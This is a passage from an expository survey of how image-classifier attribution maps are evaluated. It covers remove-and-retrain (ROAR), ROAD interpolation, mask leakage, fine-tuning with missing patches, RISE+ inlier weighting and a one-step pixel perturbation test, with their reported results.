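Grad-CAM scores higher than RISE on both CNNs but lower on the transformer. The test uses no patches, blur or noise, so an arbitrary replacement in the test can't have caused this reversal. Some disagreement between rankings would remain even if everyone used the same baseline.

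Across all 24 combinations of network and method, the maps were particularly weak on correctness. They usually found the important parts but ranked them poorly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that one number per region may be too simple to describe the network. Their reference values have a similar limit, because if either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one of them may hardly change the score.

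The test also removes the baseline only from the evaluation. RISE still covers parts of the image with a flat colour to make its maps, and these networks were trained on birds with missing parts, not on birds with flat patches over them. Its lower scores may partly reflect that colour. Hesse and colleagues offer another explanation, that RISE and Grad-CAM make maps too coarse for the birds' small parts.

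### From synthetic birds to photographs

Hesse and colleagues think their findings carry over well to real images, mainly because several match earlier results. For example, integrated gradients had also done well among gradient methods in earlier work. Such agreement is weak support where the earlier tests replaced pixels, since their results may depend on the replacement. Some findings also differ from earlier results. Taking absolute values made integrated gradients slightly worse on the birds, whereas earlier tests on single pixels had favoured absolute values.

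More realistic versions, with photographs as backgrounds and textured parts, hardly changed the scores. But the networks learned to ignore these additions, and the random backgrounds carried no information about the species. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about classifiers that rely on backgrounds, such as one that recognises huskies by snow.

Hesse and colleagues recommend using their dataset together with tests on natural images. A poor result on the birds is more informative than a good one. If a method misranks five clearly separate parts under controlled conditions, there is little reason to trust its ranking of regions in a photograph. A good result could still depend on the simple scenes, or on the training, because a network trained on ordinary photographs has seldom seen a bird without a beak.

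## Retraining the network or changing the perturbation

The FunnyBirds networks were trained on birds with missing parts, and the same idea works for photographs. A researcher can keep a simple replacement, such as a flat colour, and train the network on images that contain it. Other remedies leave the network unchanged and either give less weight to unfamiliar images or change the pixels so slightly that the image still looks the same.

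### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which evaluates an attribution method as follows.

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and do this five times.
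4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels go, the better the method.

One argument for retraining is that a colour is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it as uninformative. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified 76.68 per cent of them correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after the mean colour replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

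On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, two common attribution methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad also did worse overall, even though it averages 15 maps. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

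ROAR is expensive. With 18 methods, five levels, three datasets and five training runs each, the study needed 1,350 networks.

ROAR also computes the maps on one network but measures accuracy on others. Suppose a dog's face identifies a husky every time and the snow behind it nine times out of ten, but the original network uses only the snow. A faithful map marks the snow, and once the snow is removed, a new network learns to use the face and reaches 100 per cent accuracy. If a wrong map marks the face instead, the new network has only the snow to use and reaches 90 per cent, so the wrong map scores higher on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is a new one, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The example shows how this inference can fail. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an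 indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. The user must also still choose the replacement colour.

### When the shape of the mask gives the answer away

Retraining creates another problem, because a new network can learn from the covered area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR covers it. The new network can then answer from the position of the covered area alone, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

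They describe this leakage with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and X′ the image after replacement, then

I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′)

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits the accuracy a new network can reach. On the right, the first term is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and the test should measure this term. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known, and it offsets the second.

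In the left-or-right example, suppose that both sides are equally common and that only plain background remains after the object is removed. The class then carries one bit of information, of which the remaining pixels provide 0 bits and the mask provides 1 bit. If the fill is an obvious flat colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is 0 and the result is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill blends into the background, the altered image shows nothing of the mask, so the third term is 1 and the result is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which means the new network can only guess.

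Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training networks on the masks alone. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for complete photographs. The leak may also explain some of ROAR's surprising results. The random ranking had an advantage because its masks contain no information about the class, whereas a mask from a saliency map can trace the object.

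### Filling the gap so that the mask is hard to see

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4/6 × 0.6 + 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.5. When some neighbours are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise a filled pixel as an exact average.

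On CIFAR-10, they ranked eight attribution methods using both a flat mean colour and this interpolation. The table shows rank correlations between pairs of tests.

| Tests compared | Flat colour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion order, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deletion and insertion order, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, deletion order | 0.15 | 0.84 |
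| With and without retraining, insertion order | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings any more. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the same network that the maps explain.

Even with retraining, however, the choice of replacement still affected the results. In the deletion order, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last of four related methods with the flat colour and first with interpolation. The higher agreement between the two orders suggests that interpolation is the better choice, but it doesn't prove that the common ranking is right. Interpolation also extends the surroundings into the gap, as the generative models do, so a hole in a snowfield fills with white. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the technique works only for images,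 because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

Both tests also seem to reward smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score, and blurrier masks did better on three datasets. They found the same pattern in ROAD. This fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

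A likely reason is that a retrained network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Wang and Wang found that deletion without retraining has the opposite bias and favours scattered pixels.

ROAD is still in use. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied it to nine attribution methods on satellite images of burnt land, and the methods ranked in the same order whichever pixels were removed first. The paper presents ROAD as a way to reduce some artefacts of removing pixels, but not every effect of showing the network unfamiliar images.

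### Training with one patch missing

A mask can't leak the class if its position is random. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) uses this fact in its in-domain single deletion score.

1. Divide each image into 16 equal squares.
2. Train an existing network for 30 more rounds, with zeros in place of one random square in half of the training images.
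3. For each test image, replace each square in turn and record how far the logit for the correct class falls.
4. Add up a saliency map's values within each square, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the falls.
5. Average the correlation over all the test images.

The test compares one complete image with 16 copies that are each missing a different square. The network is trained on complete and incomplete images in the same proportion, so the test includes no kind of image that was absent from training. One network trained this way can be used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each method.

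The falls in step 3 are themselves an occlusion map, made with large squares and a zero baseline. The score measures how well other maps predict it, and occlusion with the same squares would score a perfect 1 by definition. Here are some results for ResNet-50 before and after the extra training:

| Method and its baseline | Ordinary network | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
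| Integrated gradients, uniform noise | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE, zero | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| RISE, uniform noise | 0.119 | 0.065 |

The extra training moved integrated gradients with noise ahead of Grad-CAM. Using zeros as the baseline, as the test does, helped RISE but not integrated gradients. The training also does little to prepare the network for RISE's masked images, because RISE's masks cover about half of the image, while the training masks cover a sixteenth.

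All these correlations are low, but BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, scored 0.797 with its built-in maps. Its high score makes sense because removing one patch hardly affects what the others contribute, much as in a linear model.

To test the effect of the baseline, Hesse and colleagues repeated the training and evaluation with random noise and with a strong blur. The resulting rankings correlated with the ranking for zeros at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. These rankings are far more stable than those from most deletion tests, but it is unclear how much of the stability comes from the training, because each baseline had its own network and the test never replaces more than a sixteenth of the image. Repeating the comparison on the ordinary network would separate the two effects. The result also covers only the ranking of methods, so individual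 maps may still change with the baseline.

The score describes the network after extra training, not the original. For ResNet-50, the two versions perform similarly on complete photographs. Accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. On photographs without their most important square, accuracy rose from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent. The training is meant to produce this gain, but it also makes the two versions differ most on the covered images used to calculate the score.

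Users still choose the number of squares. The rankings of methods with 4 and 64 squares had correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the ranking for 16, but most methods scored close to zero with 64. The test also removes only one square at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears in several places, such as a group of goldfish.

One way to avoid explaining a substitute network is to deploy the one that received the extra training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a language model on partly masked sentences, uses it for both the task and the evaluation, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input on which the attribution is based. Under this definition, an occlusion map of an ordinary image classifier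 would not be faithful, however accurately it recorded the changes in output.

### Training on the test's own masks

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained networks on images like those that evaluation tests produce. Some had black patches over the regions that a rough saliency map ranked highest, and others were blurred everywhere except those regions. They also tried adversarial training and focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence.

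They measured the effect with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between images. The experiment covered 12 methods, eight tests and five datasets, including birds, cars and medical images. The table gives the average change in alpha compared with ordinary training.

| Added to training | All 12 methods | Gradient-based methods | Occlusion-type methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | +0.061 | +0.003 | +0.090 |
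| Adversarial images | −0.013 | +0.039 | −0.008 |
| Focal loss | +0.032 | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| All three | +0.083 | +0.053 | +0.064 |

The tests behind these averages gave very different results. Training with masked images and focal loss raised alpha on the car photographs from 0.07 to 0.36 in a test that hides the important regions, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42 in one that unblurs a single region at a time. Training on masked images also lowered accuracy on complete bird photographs from 76.6 to 74.1 per cent, but raised it slightly on images of cars and embryos.

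A higher alpha doesn't show that the ranking is right. The training masks also follow the content of each photograph, so the network could learn to recognise a class from the shape of a mask. Random squares avoid this leak. As with the single deletion score, the maps explain the newly trained network, and the user has to choose masks for both training and testing.

*F-Fidelity* (2024), a later test, also uses extra training to make altered inputs familiar to the network. It lists other replacements, such as Gaussian blur, as future work, so the choice of replacement remains open there too.

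### Discounting unfamiliar images in RISE

A company that can't retrain a supplier's network could instead give less credit to its output on unusual images. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, do this in RISE+, which multiplies each score in the RISE sum by an inlier score s between 0 and 1:

S⁺(λ) = f(X·M₁)·s₁·M₁(λ) + … + f(X·M_N)·s_N·M_N(λ)

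A second network computes the inlier score by comparing the masked image with the typical features of each class and taking the highest similarity. This similarity is rescaled so that the complete photograph scores 1 and a fully grey image scores 0. If their similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, a masked image with a similarity of 0.35 scores (0.35 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25. Multiplying by this score reduces a class probability of 0.6 to 0.15.

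Qiu and colleagues tested RISE+ on ImageNet and on VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes. They also separately examined failed maps, about 7 per cent of the total, in which RISE had produced little more than the average of its own masks. This tends to happen when the score stays nearly the same whatever the masks hide. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Dataset and network | RISE | RISE+ | RISE, failed maps | RISE+, same images |
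|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.411 | 0.354 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.398 | 0.372 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.564 | 0.504 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.505 | 0.528 |

The gains on ImageNet were small, and the scores on VOC got worse. RISE+ did better in all eight comparisons on a modified deletion metric, but that metric uses the same inlier score as the RISE+ maps, which gives them an advantage like that of a matching baseline. In a user study, 39 participants preferred the RISE+ maps. However, the researchers had picked the photographs from those where the two maps visibly differed, and a preference can't show which map is more faithful.

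RISE+ improved the failed maps most, but that improvement may have little to do with the classifier. If f is nearly constant, it has almost no effect on how pixels compare, and the result is essentially a RISE map of the inlier score. The bright regions then show what the second network needs to recognise a class. RISE+ maps therefore explain both networks together, and in these cases mostly the second.

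The formula also counts an unusual image in full, as one on which the class score was low, because it doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. A weighted average would, so an image with a low weight would count for less. For example, if a sliding patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and the inlier score is 0.5, the same correction gives an importance of 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 instead of 0.1. The patch looks more important because it makes the image unfamiliar. This may be one reason the corrected sliding patch had mixed results. Its deletion score improved for ResNet-50 on ImageNet (0.179 to 0.152) but worsened on VOC (0.183 to 0.251).

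RISE+ also leaves the choice of baseline to the user and adds the choice of a second network. Training that network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four GPUs.

### Changing every pixel by one step

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) keeps the original network but alters pixels slightly instead of covering them. The test raises or lowers every colour value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction should lower the probability of the correct class according to the gradient. The result is usually an adversarial example. The test then undoes the changes, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest, and scores the map by the area under the curve of the class probability. A higher score is better.

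They compared this test with deletion and insertion for 14 attribution methods, using five CNNs and three datasets (everyday photographs, pets and chest X-rays). As controls, they added an edge detector and a map of uniform random noise, which should rank last.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | New test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.562 |
| Gradient | 0.293 | 0.544 |
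| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.477 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.315 |
| Random noise | 0.302 | 0.281 |

On average, plain deletion ranked the noise map above Grad-CAM and seven other methods. The gap to Grad-CAM is only 0.008, and scores varied across networks and datasets with standard deviations of 0.28 for noise and 0.15 for Grad-CAM, so the gap doesn't show that noise reliably scores better. The counts are more convincing, since noise came last in two of the 15 combinations of network and dataset under deletion and in all 15 under the new test. Method rankings also agreed somewhat better between combinations under the new test, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.47 against 0.24 for deletion.

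The three-pixel classifier shows which pixel orders score well on the new test. Its weights are (1, −2, 1), so the harmful change darkens the outer pixels and brightens the middle one. If each changes by ε, the score falls by 4ε. Undoing the change to pixel 2 restores 2ε, and undoing either of the others restores ε. The best order therefore starts with the pixel that has the largest absolute weight, and the brightness of the photograph doesn't matter. A change of one step is so small that a deep network should respond almost linearly too. This would explain why SmoothGrad and the plain gradient rank first on the test, and why the probability rose or stayed level in 97 per cent of the steps.

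Like the bare gradient, the test therefore measures sensitivity rather than contribution. It avoids some problems of a baseline, since a black pixel no longer gets zero importance just for being black. But the dog stays fully visible, so the test can't show what the network would do without it. SmoothGrad ranked first in this test but did worse than a random ranking in ROAR, which removes the pixels' content and tests whether a new network can classify the images without it.

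The user still has to choose the size of the change. With larger changes, the curves began to fluctuate as they do under deletion. The test also needs the network's gradients, and it skips photographs where the small change does not alter the prediction.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) goes back to covered images but compares the network's internal activity on the covered image with its activity on the original photograph. Two images can produce the same class score through different features, and a map that keeps the score high through different features may not explain the original prediction. The comparison uses the unaltered network, but the user still has to choose a reference image to fill the covered areas.
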